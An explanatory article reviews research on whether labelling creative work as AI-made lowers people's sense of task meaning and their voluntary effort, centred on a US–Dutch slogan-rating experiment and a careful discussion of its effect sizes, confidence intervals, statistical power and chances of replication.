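# Does crediting creative work to AI lower people's sense of meaning and their effort? The evidence and its limits

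## Why knowing that AI did the creative part could matter

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, music or computer code on request. People who use it for creative and office work now often have it make a first version, which they then judge, correct or finish. Researchers in economics, psychology and management have begun to ask how this affects them. Suppose a manager asks an employee to rate three slogans for a health campaign and mentions that AI wrote them. Does the employee care less about the ratings than if a human professional had written the slogans? If the manager then invites further ideas, does the employee bother to think of one?

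*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind in the United States and the Netherlands. People who believed that AI had written the slogans found the task slightly less meaningful and were less likely to offer a slogan of their own. The slogans and the rating task stayed the same, so it is not obvious why beliefs about who wrote the slogans should change anyone's behaviour. The explanations draw on nearly two decades of experiments about what makes people willing to work, and on several ideas that people tend to confuse in everyday speech.

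### The terms

A manager at a charity might give a worker a fundraising letter, say that AI drafted it, and ask the worker to check it before it goes out.

*Task meaning* is how significant or worthwhile a person finds a particular activity. The worker may think that this check matters because a careless sentence could reduce donations. *Work meaning* is how significant or worthwhile a person finds their job as a whole. The worker can believe in the charity and still find the checking pointless, so task meaning can fall without lowering work meaning. Job satisfaction is different from both. Nikolova and Cnossen (2020), in *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It*, give the example of teachers and nurses, who may find their daily duties stressful and unpleasant and still regard them as meaningful.

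*Voluntary effort* is work a person does beyond what the job requires or pays for, such as writing a better opening paragraph when nobody asked for one. *Intrinsic motivation* is wanting to do something for its own sake rather than for a reward, as when someone writes letters on a free evening because they enjoy it. Nikolova and Cnossen follow self-determination theory, a psychological account in which intrinsic motivation comes from three needs: having a say in what one does, feeling able to do it well, and having good relationships with the people around one.

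Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, defines *sense of agency* as the feeling of control over actions and their consequences. The usual example is flipping a light switch and feeling that you made the room brighten. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that psychologists have concentrated on movements and their effects and have hardly measured the step before them, the experience of making the decision. Generative AI can shape that earlier step. The charity worker still presses "send", and the letter still brings in money, but the worker may not feel that they decided what it asks for.

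*Psychological ownership* is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, even if someone else legally owns it, as when a charity worker calls the charity's letter "my letter". Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, note that people can feel this way about immaterial things as well as objects. According to research brought together in *The convergence paradox*, a theoretical paper from 2026, the feeling comes from control over the thing, close knowledge of it, and putting something of oneself into it. Someone who receives a finished draft and only corrects the punctuation gets little of any of these.

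### Believing, using and forgetting

People who argue about AI and motivation often treat three different events as one: believing that AI made something, using AI to make something, and losing an ability after leaving the work to AI for long enough.

Belief is the narrowest of these. An *AI label* is a statement that AI made a piece of work, whether or not it did. A *label experiment* shows everyone the same work but randomly varies who is credited, so any difference between the groups comes from the credit alone. However, nobody in the experiment uses an AI tool, which Nikolova and colleagues name as the main disadvantage of their design.

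Using AI also changes how long the work takes, how hard it is, how good it turns out, and how much of it the person controls. *The convergence paradox* cites experiments in which people who produced text with AI felt less ownership of it even when they formally claimed authorship. A label experiment cannot detect this because its participants did not produce the text.

*Deskilling*, the loss of an ability because a person no longer practises it, is separate from either. An enthusiastic user of AI can lose a skill and still find the work worthwhile, while someone who finds AI-made slogans depressing can go on writing good ones for years. A drop in task meaning during a short survey is therefore not evidence of lost skill, although a lasting drop in the wish to practise could in time lead to deskilling.

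### Why economists study meaning

Much of the research on meaning and effort comes from economics, which is a little surprising because the standard economic model of work leaves out meaning. In that model, as Cassar and Meier (2018) describe it in *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning*, people exchange time and effort for money. They dislike both effort and giving up leisure, so an employer who wants more effort has to design better pay.

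Plenty of behaviour does not fit this view. Academics work on weekends without extra pay, and scientists accept lower wages for the freedom to pursue and publish their own research. Cassar and Meier also describe a field experiment in which reminding fundraising callers of their job's social purpose raised the number of pledges by 124%. In an international survey of about 100,000 people in 47 countries, close to 77% said it was important or very important to them that a job be useful to society. Economists have nonetheless written rather little about meaningful work. *The Economics of Meaningful Work* (Hendriks and Cnossen, 2026) reports a search of the better-ranked quarter of economics journals that found 43 relevant articles.

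Economists care about meaning at work because it seems to go with outcomes they already measure. Using surveys of workers in 30 European countries, Nikolova and Cnossen found that workers who scored ten points higher on their index of work meaning were absent about one day less a year and intended to retire 2.5 years later. These are correlations, and workers with a good boss or good health may well do better on all three measures. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence about cause in *Meaning at Work*. They randomly chose which of 2,976 office employees of a multinational company to invite to a programme of reading, essay writing and a workshop on personal purpose, and followed them for two years. Fewer of the invited employees fell below the company's performance standard. About half of that improvement came from weak performers doing better and about half from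 weak performers leaving, which they did more often after thinking about what they wanted from work.

Ashraf and colleagues add meaning to the standard model by assuming that it makes effort less burdensome. Cnossen and Nikolova, in *Work Meaningfulness and Effort*, propose a related model in which motivation makes effort less unpleasant, and they find that work meaning and effort rise together in Dutch survey data. In a simplified version, suppose a person earns *w* for each unit of effort *e*, and the unpleasantness of that effort, in money terms, is *e*²/2*m*, where a larger *m* means more meaning. The person does best by choosing *e* = *w* × *m*, so doubling the meaning raises effort as much as doubling the pay.

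The formula also implies that if *w* is zero, effort is zero, however meaningful the task. Yet people do write slogans that nobody pays for. To explain that, the model needs a second term for the value a person gets from contributing at all. An AI label might then make the effort feel harder or the contribution seem less valuable.

### What happens when work loses its point

The best-known experiment in this literature, reported in *Man's search for meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008), used toys. The paper deliberately uses a minimal definition of meaning, in which labour is meaningful if somebody recognises it, even just by acknowledging that it is complete, or if it has some point or purpose.

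Researchers paid 40 male Harvard undergraduates to assemble Bionicles, 40-piece Lego figures that took about ten minutes each. The pay was $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that, down to a minimum of 2 cents. The students' only decision was when to stop. For 20 of them, the finished figures stayed on the desk. For the other 20, the experimenter took the last figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed the same pieces back. Both groups had the same pay, instructions and figures, and the experimenter kept a visible count for both.

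Students whose figures were left intact built 10.6 on average, compared with 7.2 for students who watched theirs being taken apart. The median reservation wage, the lowest pay at which a person will still do the work, was about 40% higher in the second group ($1.40 versus $1.01).

Ariely and colleagues had already run a version with paper. They asked 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find pairs of the letter *s* on sheets of random letters, for 55 cents at first and 5 cents less for each further sheet. One group wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked over each one and filed it. For the second group, the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking at them, and for the third, put them straight into a shredder. The groups completed an average of 9.03, 6.77 and 6.34 sheets. Students in the shredder group could have handed in unfinished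 sheets and collected the money, so people who cared only about pay and effort should have kept going longest there, but that group stopped earliest. Ignoring the sheets lowered the average by 2.26, and shredding them lowered it by only 0.43 more.

These were small groups of students at two elite universities, and they knew that they were taking part in research. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested the idea in a real labour market. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, and none of the workers knew that the job was an experiment. Everyone had the same task of clicking on the centre of each of 90 cells in a medical image. They earned 10 cents for the first image and a cent less for each one after that, down to 2 cents. One group read that they were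 marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, along with a thank-you. Another read only about "objects of interest". A third read the same bare instructions and a warning that nobody would keep their work.

Of the workers who learned about the tumours, 80.6% completed at least one image, against 76.2% of those who got no explanation and 72.3% of those who knew their work would be discarded. Knowing the purpose also led more people to continue, with 45.6% of the tumour group labelling five or more images, against 37.1% of the group without an explanation. It did not make them clearly more accurate. In the group whose work was discarded, the share of cells marked within two pixels of the centre was 7.2 percentage points lower than in the group without an explanation, though the two groups labelled about as many images.

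The discard group may have done worse work because they knew nobody would check it, whatever they felt about the task. When Chandler and Kapelner asked people afterwards how meaningful the job had been, this group's ratings were not significantly lower than those of the group given no explanation. The tumour group both rated the task as more meaningful and did more of it. Effort and reported meaning can therefore change together or separately, and a study that measures only one provides little evidence about the other.

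Neither experiment involves AI, and both interfere with the purpose or fate of the person's own work. An AI label changes only what people believe about work that came before theirs. *When the Meaning of Work Has Disappeared* describes an experiment that is somewhat closer to this case. An unexpected cancellation let the researchers truthfully tell workers that a job they had already finished had been for nothing. Learning this made the workers put much less effort into their next task, although the news did not make that task any more pointless.

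### How to read the numbers

Studies in this field report results in several ways, which can make the same result look large or small.

A *percentage point* is a unit for the plain difference between two percentages. In the image-labelling experiment, the share of workers who did five or more images rose from 37.1% to 45.6%, or by 8.5 percentage points. Researchers can also state this gap *relative to a baseline*, here 37.1%. Dividing 8.5 by 37.1 gives a rise of nearly 23%. Both figures are correct. About 8 or 9 more workers in every hundred did at least five images, which made that group almost a quarter larger. A percentage of a low baseline can sound dramatic, so it helps to know the baseline. Chandler and Kapelner print "8.5%" where they mean percentage points. Ashraf and colleagues give both forms, reporting that the invitation to their programme raised the yearly rate at which people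 left the company by 2.8 points, or 21% over a starting rate of 13.2%.

Ratings need another measure, because a point on a five-point scale is not equivalent to a point on a seven-point scale. The *standard deviation* (SD) describes how spread out people's answers are. If answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. Dividing the gap between two groups by the SD gives an effect that readers can compare across scales. Adult men's heights have an SD of roughly 7 centimetres, so an effect of 0.1 SD on height would be 7 millimetres, which good measurement could detect but people wouldn't notice by eye.

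By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher average scores higher about 56 times in 100 at 0.2 SD and about 71 times at 0.8 SD, compared with 50 times if there is no effect. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, workers who heard about tumours rated the task's meaning at 4.37 out of 5, against 3.54 for workers given no explanation. With an SD of a little over 1, this is an effect of about 0.8 SD, but it came from a rather heavy-handed message in which workers heard words such as "tumour" and "cells" 16 times before they began.

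These estimates come from a sample, and a second sample would give slightly different ones. A *confidence interval* is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, by convention at the 95% level. It usually extends about two *standard errors* to either side of the estimate, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next. The 8.5-point rise in keen workers has a standard error of 2.4 points, so its interval runs from about 4 to 13 points. The purpose of the task almost certainly mattered, but how much is quite uncertain. For the warning that nobody would keep the work, the estimated drop in participation is 4.0 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the interval runs from a drop of about 8 points to practically zero.

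When an interval includes zero, the study cannot rule out that there is no effect, but it has not shown that there is none. Often it cannot rule out a fairly large effect either. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many participants.

### Two opposite predictions

Nikolova and colleagues argue that people judge the worth of their work partly by its place in a longer process. Rating a slogan can seem necessary and important, or like a formality, depending on what the rater thinks happened earlier. On this view, an AI label could either lower or raise raters' sense of meaning and their effort.

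The pessimistic case assumes that inventing the slogan is the valuable step, because it has traditionally taken human time, skill and intention. If a machine has already invented it, the next person only checks and approves it. That person has little left to decide, which is a loss of agency at the level Kong thinks psychologists have neglected, and the task may no longer feel like part of a shared human project.

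Voluntary effort might fall for a related reason. If software can write slogans, an amateur may see little point in adding another. But an amateur might feel just as superfluous next to a marketing professional, so the AI label lowers effort in this way only if a machine's work discourages people more than an expert's does. It might do so by threatening their identity. People who think of imagination as distinctively human may feel that AI has devalued their contribution before they make it, and so not make it. If so, the label should most discourage people who think of themselves as creative.

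The same facts also support an optimistic case. A machine's draft needs a human to check it, and the management scholar Ethan Mollick popularised the phrase "human in the loop" for this role. People rating a professional's slogans may suspect that the professional knows better, but with a machine's slogans they may feel that only they have any judgement, and so find the rating more meaningful. The AI label could also raise voluntary effort, if people want to show that they can add what the machine cannot, or simply see a mediocre slogan and think they can beat it.

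Much of the disagreement between the two cases depends on how good the person believes the AI to be. Someone impressed by AI has less reason to add a slogan than someone who thinks AI writes badly. Distrust of AI could therefore increase effort, even in a person who finds the task less meaningful because AI was involved. Meaning and effort also do not have to move in the same direction, as the discard group in the image-labelling experiment showed. So Nikolova and colleagues left the direction open in both of their hypotheses, about task meaning and voluntary effort.

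## The slogan experiment in the United States and the Netherlands

In early 2025 Nikolova and colleagues ran a label experiment in a short online questionnaire, using three slogans for a campaign about drinking water. It had 1,511 participants in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands.

### What a participant saw

The questionnaire began with a few lines on public health. American participants read that more than half of the population drinks less than the recommended three 16-ounce glasses of water a day, or about 1.4 litres. Dutch participants read that two-thirds of the Dutch drink less than the recommended 1.5 litres. Both texts said that dehydration causes tiredness and poor concentration, and asked participants to evaluate slogans to help the researchers understand how slogans can encourage people to drink more water. The researchers did not promise that a real campaign would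 use the winning slogan.

Before seeing the three slogans, participants rated how meaningful they found the task of evaluating one, from 1 (not meaningful at all) to 7 (extremely meaningful). They started out finding it fairly meaningful, with an average rating of 4.87 in the United States and 5.09 in the Netherlands. With these ratings, the researchers could compare each person's later answer with their starting point and check that random assignment had produced similar groups. In both countries, the two groups' average first ratings differed by less than 0.03 points.

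One group then read that "AI-powered marketing software" had created the slogans, and the other read that "a marketing professional" had. The first American slogan was "Don't wait, hydrate!", and the other two were similar rhymes. The Dutch participants rated three rhymes in their own language, which were not translations of the American ones. Both groups in each country rated the same slogans, so the comparison between the labels is exact within a country, but a difference between the countries could come partly from the slogans. Nikolova and colleagues do not report who wrote the slogans, but at least half of the participants must have read a false credit.

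Participants rated each slogan from 1 to 5 for creativity and for persuasiveness, with a short definition of each on the screen. They then answered the meaning question again, this time worded in the past tense. In two further questions, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the credited author, either the software or the professional, to write a creative slogan and a persuasive one.

These trust questions name the author a second time, which also reminds participants of the label. In the United States, all participants rated the task's meaning before answering them. In the Netherlands, the researchers departed from their original plan and randomly assigned half of the participants to answer the trust questions first. The order did not detectably change the label's effect on meaning or effort.

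The study measured voluntary effort with an optional last question, "Do you have a slogan idea of your own?" The three researchers each read the answers independently and counted an answer as a slogan if at least two of them judged it to be a genuine one. They do not report how often they disagreed, or whether they could see which group an answer came from.

The measure is a yes or no, so a rhyme that took someone ten seconds counts as much as one that took ten minutes. The question was whether people *have* an idea, so someone who left the box empty may have been unwilling to think of one, or may have thought for a while and found nothing. The researchers call the result effort, which is reasonable for an unpaid contribution at the end of a survey, but it also reflects inspiration.

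### Who took part

Both surveys used standing panels of people who regularly answer questions online. The American survey used the Understanding America Study, a panel of about 15,000 members run by the University of Southern California. Its organisers selected 2,308 members in February and March 2025, and about 65% completed the questionnaire. The Dutch survey used Tilburg University's LISS panel, which has about 7,000 members from 5,000 households. *Machines and Meaning*, the archive entry for the Dutch survey by Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, dates it to 7 to 29 April 2025 and describes a random sample of panel members aged 16 and over. Of the 2,825 people selected, about 75% completed the survey. The entry lists 2,116 complete responses, one fewer than the paper.

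Both panels are *probability-based*, meaning the organisers invite people chosen at random instead of taking whoever signs up on a website. This is an advantage over most research on AI and meaning, which tends to use small groups of online volunteers. The economist Arie Kapteyn developed both panels, and they share much of their method.

The term "nationally representative" needs some qualification. About 60% of the American participants had completed tertiary education and only about 41% were men. The researchers corrected for this in the American results with *survey weights*, which count some people's answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population, but they did not use weights when they combined the two countries. In both countries roughly half of the participants were 55 or older, and only a little over half of the Americans and half of the Dutch were in work. The study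 therefore covers the adult public, only some of whom might have to check an AI's drafts for a living.

### What the label changed

For each outcome, Nikolova and colleagues estimated the gap between the AI-label and human-label groups, adjusting for age, gender, education, employment, marital status and household income. Because assignment was random, these adjustments should not have changed the estimates much, and they did not. In the Netherlands, the AI-label group happened to be somewhat older, less educated and more often married, but adjusting for this changed the estimated fall in slogans only from 4.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

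A negative number in the table means that the outcome was lower with the AI label than with the human one.

| Outcome | United States | Netherlands | Both pooled | Pooled, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task meaning (points on a 1–7 scale) | −0.104 | −0.070 | −0.087 | −0.07 |
| Offering a slogan (percentage points) | −0.5 | −4.4 | −3.4 | – |
| Trust in the author to write a creative slogan (1–5) | −0.475 | −0.306 | −0.384 | about −0.37 |
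| Trust in the author to write a persuasive slogan (1–5) | −0.499 | −0.303 | −0.376 | about −0.37 |
| Rating of the slogans' creativity (1–5) | −0.055 | −0.111 | −0.094 | about −0.11 |
| Rating of the slogans' persuasiveness (1–5) | −0.088 | −0.082 | −0.088 | about −0.11 |

The AI label had a small effect on task meaning, and neither country's estimate is distinguishable from zero on its own. Participants who saw the slogans credited to a professional also found the task less meaningful after doing it than before, by 0.13 points in the United States and 0.47 in the Netherlands. The Dutch drop was nearly seven times the further drop that the AI label caused there. The slogans may have been a disappointment, since even people who thought a professional had written them rated them only about 3 out of 5.

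*When people think AI did the creative work*, the three researchers' summary for general readers of the Brookings think tank, argues that even small effects could add up if workers see AI-made output often. People could equally get used to the label and stop reacting to it, and a survey that people answer once can't show which happens.

The fall in voluntary effort is easier to picture. About 26% of all participants offered a slogan. With the AI label, the share was 3.4 percentage points lower than with the human one, so that of every hundred people in each group, three or four fewer wrote something. Relative to the baseline this is a fall of about 13%. (The Brookings summary has a misprint here and calls it an increase.)

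Most of the fall comes from the Dutch sample. The American estimate is close to zero, although the difference between the countries is small enough to be due to chance. Nikolova and colleagues suspect that Americans were also affected, but less, and that the American sample was too small to detect the effect.

The pooled fall of 3.4 points is larger than the average of the two national falls, 0.5 and 4.4 points, which is about 2.8 after allowing for the different numbers of participants. The likely reason is that the American figure uses survey weights and the pooled figure does not. Without weights, the American fall would have to be about 2 points to produce the pooled figure. The American result therefore seems to depend a good deal on how the answers are weighted, and the pooled estimate describes the people who took part better than it describes either nation.

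The largest effect was on trust. People trusted the software less than the professional by about 0.37 SD, roughly five times the effect on meaning. They also rated the same slogans as slightly less creative and less persuasive under the AI label. Nikolova and colleagues take both results as a sign that participants noticed the label, which would mean that the small effect on meaning is not simply due to people skipping the sentence that contained the label.

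The slogan ratings are better evidence than the trust answers that participants noticed the label. Someone who had skimmed past the label could still answer a question like "how much do you trust AI software to write a creative slogan?" from a general opinion of AI. The slogan ratings came before any reminder, so they could differ by label only if people took it in when they first saw it. They differed by just 0.11 SD, and in the American sample the difference was not distinguishable from zero. Some participants may well have missed the label until they reached the trust questions. That would have diluted the effect on meaning for the Americans, who rated meaning before the reminder, but not the effect on effort, because everyone saw the reminder before being invited to write a slogan.

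### Whether some people reacted more than others

Some groups might mind AI much more than others, which an average would not show. Nikolova and colleagues therefore compared the label's effect by age, gender, tertiary education and employment status. They detected no differences in its effect on either meaning or effort, although men and people with tertiary education were six or seven percentage points more likely to offer a slogan.

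These comparisons are much less precise than the main estimate, however. For meaning, the standard error on each is about as large as the whole effect of the label, so the researchers could have missed one group reacting twice as strongly as another. The AI label lowered meaning by about 0.15 points among people out of work and about 0.03 among people in work. But it lowered voluntary effort by about 2 percentage points among people out of work and nearly 5 among those in work. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance, so these results don't settle whether workers are more or less sensitive to AI than people out of work.

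The researchers also compared the label's effect on participants above and below the median for five personality traits, which both panels had measured in earlier surveys. The most notable difference was among Dutch participants, where the AI label reduced task meaning by 0.219 points for those with lower conscientiousness, a trait that includes being organised and dutiful, but had almost no effect for those with higher conscientiousness. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that conscientious people may still find a task worthwhile whoever did the earlier part.

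This explanation is plausible but probably not reliable. Five traits, two outcomes and two countries make twenty comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in twenty will look significant by chance. The American results are also nearly the reverse of the Dutch pattern. In the United States, the label lowered meaning by 0.007 points among less conscientious people and by 0.219 among more conscientious people, though that difference could be due to chance.

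### Why the label might discourage people

An economist might first guess that the slogans are missing because people leave work to a machine that does it better. Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this. A recruiter has to decide whether a job candidate is good and gets a hint from an AI. The recruiter can also examine the application properly, which always gives the right answer but takes effort. If a right decision is worth 1 and the effort subtracts 0.2, examining the application is worthwhile only when the hint leaves the chance that the candidate is good between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, following the AI is right more than 80% of the time and takes no effort. A more accurate AI leaves fewer candidates in that range, so the recruiter examines fewer applications.

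Dell'Acqua then tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés either without AI or with an AI whose quality was randomly varied. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on the résumés than those with a worse one, and judged the candidates less accurately.

In this account, people who doubt the machine work harder. But participants in the slogan experiment trusted the software clearly less than the marketing professional and thought less of its slogans, and fewer of them wrote a slogan of their own when the AI was credited. If they had held back only because they thought the author was more skilled, they should have held back more when the professional was credited. So deference to a superior machine doesn't seem to be the main reason the AI label had this effect.

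The answers on trust do not rule out one version of the idea. The trust questions are about how well the software writes, but it can also write any number of slogans at almost no cost. A person might find each slogan mediocre and still feel that a campaign that uses the software has no shortage of them. The researchers did not ask about this.

Another possibility is that low trust caused the low effort. Dell'Acqua cites earlier work in which mistrust may have led people to make less effort with an AI partner than with a human one. A participant might feel, for instance, that organisers who hand a health campaign to unreliable software do not care much about it, and so see no reason to care more themselves. If so, effort should have fallen most where trust fell most. But trust fell by nearly half a point in the United States and by 0.3 in the Netherlands, and the participants who stopped offering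 slogans were Dutch. People might also have contributed less because they found the task less meaningful, but the estimated fall in meaning was larger in the United States too. This comparison favours neither explanation, though it is weak evidence because it covers only two countries and the estimates are so uncertain.

*Machines and Meaning* (Milanova, Nikolova and Wang, 2025), the experiment's public registration, proposed a more direct test, a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The researchers planned to test whether trust and the ratings of the slogans explained the label's effects on meaning and effort, but the finished paper contains no such analysis. Even a mediation analysis would not have settled the question, because the label people saw was randomly assigned but their trust in it was not. A participant in a bad mood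 might both distrust the software and leave the box empty, without one causing the other.

To check whether the results merely reflected how engaged participants were, Nikolova and colleagues adjusted for how interesting participants said they had found the survey or its topic. Interested people offered many more slogans, but the estimated effect of the label barely changed, from −3.4 to −3.3 points. If the label had worked by making the exercise dull, the adjustment should have removed more of the effect. This is a rough test, because participants gave the rating at the end and on a five-point scale.

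*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), a theoretical paper by an economist, fits the pattern rather better. It assumes that workers value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. A machine that can do the task doesn't make the work less useful, but it reduces the difference a worker makes, even if nobody ever uses it. In the slogan experiment, the campaign would be as useful as before, but an amateur's contribution would no longer seem to make much difference. This could happen even if nobody thought the software was brilliant. In the simple model of effort described earlier, the label would lower the value of contributing at all.

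The theory does not explain, though, why software would make an amateur feel more superfluous than a human professional would. Also, by 2025 most participants in the human-label group presumably knew that software could write slogans. If the mere existence of such software takes away some meaning, as Gans's theory implies, both groups had already lost that meaning before the experiment began. Comparing the groups would then measure only the extra effect of being reminded of the software and miss the larger loss.

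In the Brookings summary, the researchers rely on lost ownership as an explanation, warning employers about workers who lose "a sense of ownership over the task". Lost ownership may matter a lot in offices where people used to write the first draft themselves, but it explains less in this experiment. Participants in both groups judged slogans that somebody else had written, and neither group had more control over the slogans or had put more of themselves into them.

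Fear of replacement is also hard to judge. People with jobs, who have more to lose from capable software than pensioners do, cut back somewhat more on offering slogans, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment offers little support for the idea that AI threatens people's creative identity. Dutch participants who scored high on imagination were about ten points more likely to offer a slogan than those who scored low, and the AI label appeared to discourage them a little more. In the United States, where the nearest equivalent trait was openness, the label appeared to discourage the more open people less. Neither difference in the label's effect is statistically detectable, and neither trait is quite the same as thinking of oneself as a creative person.

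Nikolova and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes. They name job replacement, reduced ownership and fewer chances for self-expression as candidates, and leave the matter to later research. Every participant read that either software or a professional had written the slogans. The 3.4-point gap could therefore mean that the AI label discouraged people, but it could also mean that the human label encouraged them, perhaps because helping a person feels friendlier than helping a program. Telling these apart would require a third group that sees the slogans with no credit. If that group offered slogans as rarely as the AI-label group did, the explanation would have to start with what people like about working alongside a human.

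## How large and how certain the slogan result is

In the pooled estimates, the AI label lowered task meaning by 0.087 points on a seven-point scale and cut the share of people who offered a slogan by 3.4 percentage points. The true effect on meaning could plausibly be anywhere from small to almost zero. The true loss of voluntary effort could be anywhere from too small for a campaign organiser to notice to nearly a quarter of all contributions.

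### What the intervals allow

Nikolova and colleagues report a standard error of 0.043 for meaning, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.17 to −0.003 around the estimate of −0.087. An average fall of 0.087 is equivalent to about nine people in a hundred giving a rating one point lower and the rest not changing their answer. The ends of the interval correspond to 17 people in a hundred and to almost nobody. In standard deviations, the estimate is −0.066 and the interval extends only to about −0.13, well short of the 0.2 conventionally called small. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that one such label does not damage task meaning much, but weaker evidence that it does any damage at all.

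The estimated effect on voluntary effort has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a fall of 0.7. Relative to the 25.9% of all participants who offered a slogan, that is a fall of between 2.5% and 24%. The estimate implies that the 1,845 people given the AI label wrote about 63 fewer slogans than they would have under the human label, with an interval of 12 to 113.

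| Outcome | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value | Chance that a same-sized repeat is significant, if the estimate is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in meaning, pooled (points) | −0.087 | 0.043 | −0.171 to −0.003 | 0.04 | 53% |
| Second meaning rating, pooled (points) | −0.077 | 0.040 | −0.155 to +0.001 | 0.05 | 49% |
| Offering a slogan, pooled (percentage points) | −3.4 | 1.4 | −6.1 to −0.7 | 0.015 | 68% |
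| Offering a slogan, Netherlands | −4.4 | 1.9 | −8.1 to −0.7 | 0.02 | 64% |
| Offering a slogan, United States | −0.5 | 2.8 | −6.0 to +5.0 | 0.86 | 5% |

The *p-value* is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the label had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when its p-value is below 0.05, which is equivalent to the 95% interval excluding zero.

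The table has two rows for meaning because Nikolova and colleagues analysed it in two ways. One analysis compared the groups on the change from each person's first rating to their second. The other compared the second ratings, adjusted for the first, and gives a difference of −0.077 (−0.047 SD), just short of significance at the 5% level.

Most of the gap between the two estimates seems to come from chance differences in the first ratings, which were about 0.02 points higher in the AI-label group. People who give an unusually high first rating tend to give a more ordinary second one, whatever they read in between, and a simple subtraction counts some of that drift as an effect of the label. The adjusted comparison allows for the drift and is slightly more precise. It is probably the better estimate, although the "0.07 standard deviations" in the paper's conclusion comes from the −0.087 estimate.

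### What a repeat would probably find

A study's *statistical power* is the chance that it will get a significant result, given some true effect. For meaning, the standard error is 0.043, so an estimate must be at least 0.084 points from zero to be significant. If the true effect is 0.087, it is barely above that threshold, so about half of same-sized repeats would miss it. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) gives the general rule that a same-sized repeat of a result with a p-value of 0.05 has 50% power if the original estimate is right. For the slogans, the threshold is 2.7 points and the estimate is 3.4, so about two in three repeats would succeed if that estimate is right. If success on one outcome is independent of success on the other, only a little over a third of repeats would find both effects.

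Even these odds are generous, because they are calculated as if the estimates were right. When the true effect is smaller than a study's threshold for significance, the study can reach significance only by overestimating the effect. If the label really lowers meaning by 0.0435 points, half the estimate, a study of this size would reach significance about 17% of the time. Those significant studies would report an average fall of about 0.107 points, two and a half times the true effect. Even if the true effect were exactly 0.087, only half of the studies would reach significance, and they would report an average fall of about 0.12.

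Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the exaggeration grows as power falls, and that when power is 50% or less, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In the example with the halved effect, those intervals would contain it about 85% of the time.

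Their remedy is to shrink estimates towards zero by an amount that depends on how large such effects usually are. If the true effects of labels like this one were typically within about 0.065 points of zero, the best guess for the effect on meaning would be around −0.06 instead of −0.087. The 0.065 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured enough such labels to know how large their effects usually are.

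The winner's curse arises when studies are selected for their results. Nikolova and colleagues registered the study and left the direction of both hypotheses open, so they could have reported a null result without embarrassment. If they had been certain to publish whatever they found, their estimate would be as likely to be too low as too high. But readers, editors and journalists pay more attention to studies that find an effect, and anyone who hears of this experiment for that reason should expect the true effect to be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

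Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, used the spread of published results in several fields to estimate how often a repeat of the same size would succeed. For a p-value of 0.05, they put the chance at 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology, 10% in a set of social-science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, and 34% in a larger collection of randomised trials in economics. Their method predicted the outcomes of actual replications slightly better than markets in which academics had bet on them.

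The meaning result has a p-value of about 0.04, so its chance of replicating is more plausibly a quarter to a third than a half. For the slogan result, with a p-value of 0.015, the figures for experimental economics suggest a chance between 25% and 40%, nearer the upper end. Vu and Faridani found that results replicate more often in fields with larger samples, which favours the slogan experiment, with its 3,628 participants. Their figures for experimental economics put the chance of replication at 19% for a p-value of 0.10 and 25% for 0.05. Because the chance changes little as a result crosses the 0.05 threshold, it matters little which version of the meaning estimate one prefers.

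Simple formulas also overestimate the chance of replication in medical research. *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication* (2025) compares two estimates for a result with a p-value of 0.001. One common formula gives an 83% chance of successful replication, while an estimate based on a large database of clinical trials gives 64%.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (April 2026), the largest recent check on published work, reports new tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers, nearly all with ample power to find the original effect. About half of the papers held up, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. If the slogan results shrank in the same proportion, the label would lower meaning by 0.035 points and the share of people offering a slogan by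 about 1.4 percentage points. This benchmark is pessimistic because the papers date from 2009 to 2018, when preregistration was much rarer, and few can have used two probability-based national panels, as the slogan study did.

A failed repeat would not settle much either. Vu and Faridani estimate that a result in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of reflecting an effect very close to zero. One failed repeat of the same size raises that chance only to 21%, while one success lowers it to 2%. A larger repeat would be more useful. It would need about 7,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.087 points in meaning, or about 28,000 if the true effect is half that. For the same chance of detecting a fall of 3.4 points in slogans, it would need about 4,800.

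### The registered plan and the finished paper

Milanova and colleagues registered the experiment on 10 February 2025, with task meaning as the primary outcome and effort, which they called "effort/engagement", as the secondary one. The more secure of the two results is therefore on the secondary outcome. At a more cautious significance threshold of 2.5%, halved to allow for two outcomes, the slogan result remains significant but the result on meaning does not.

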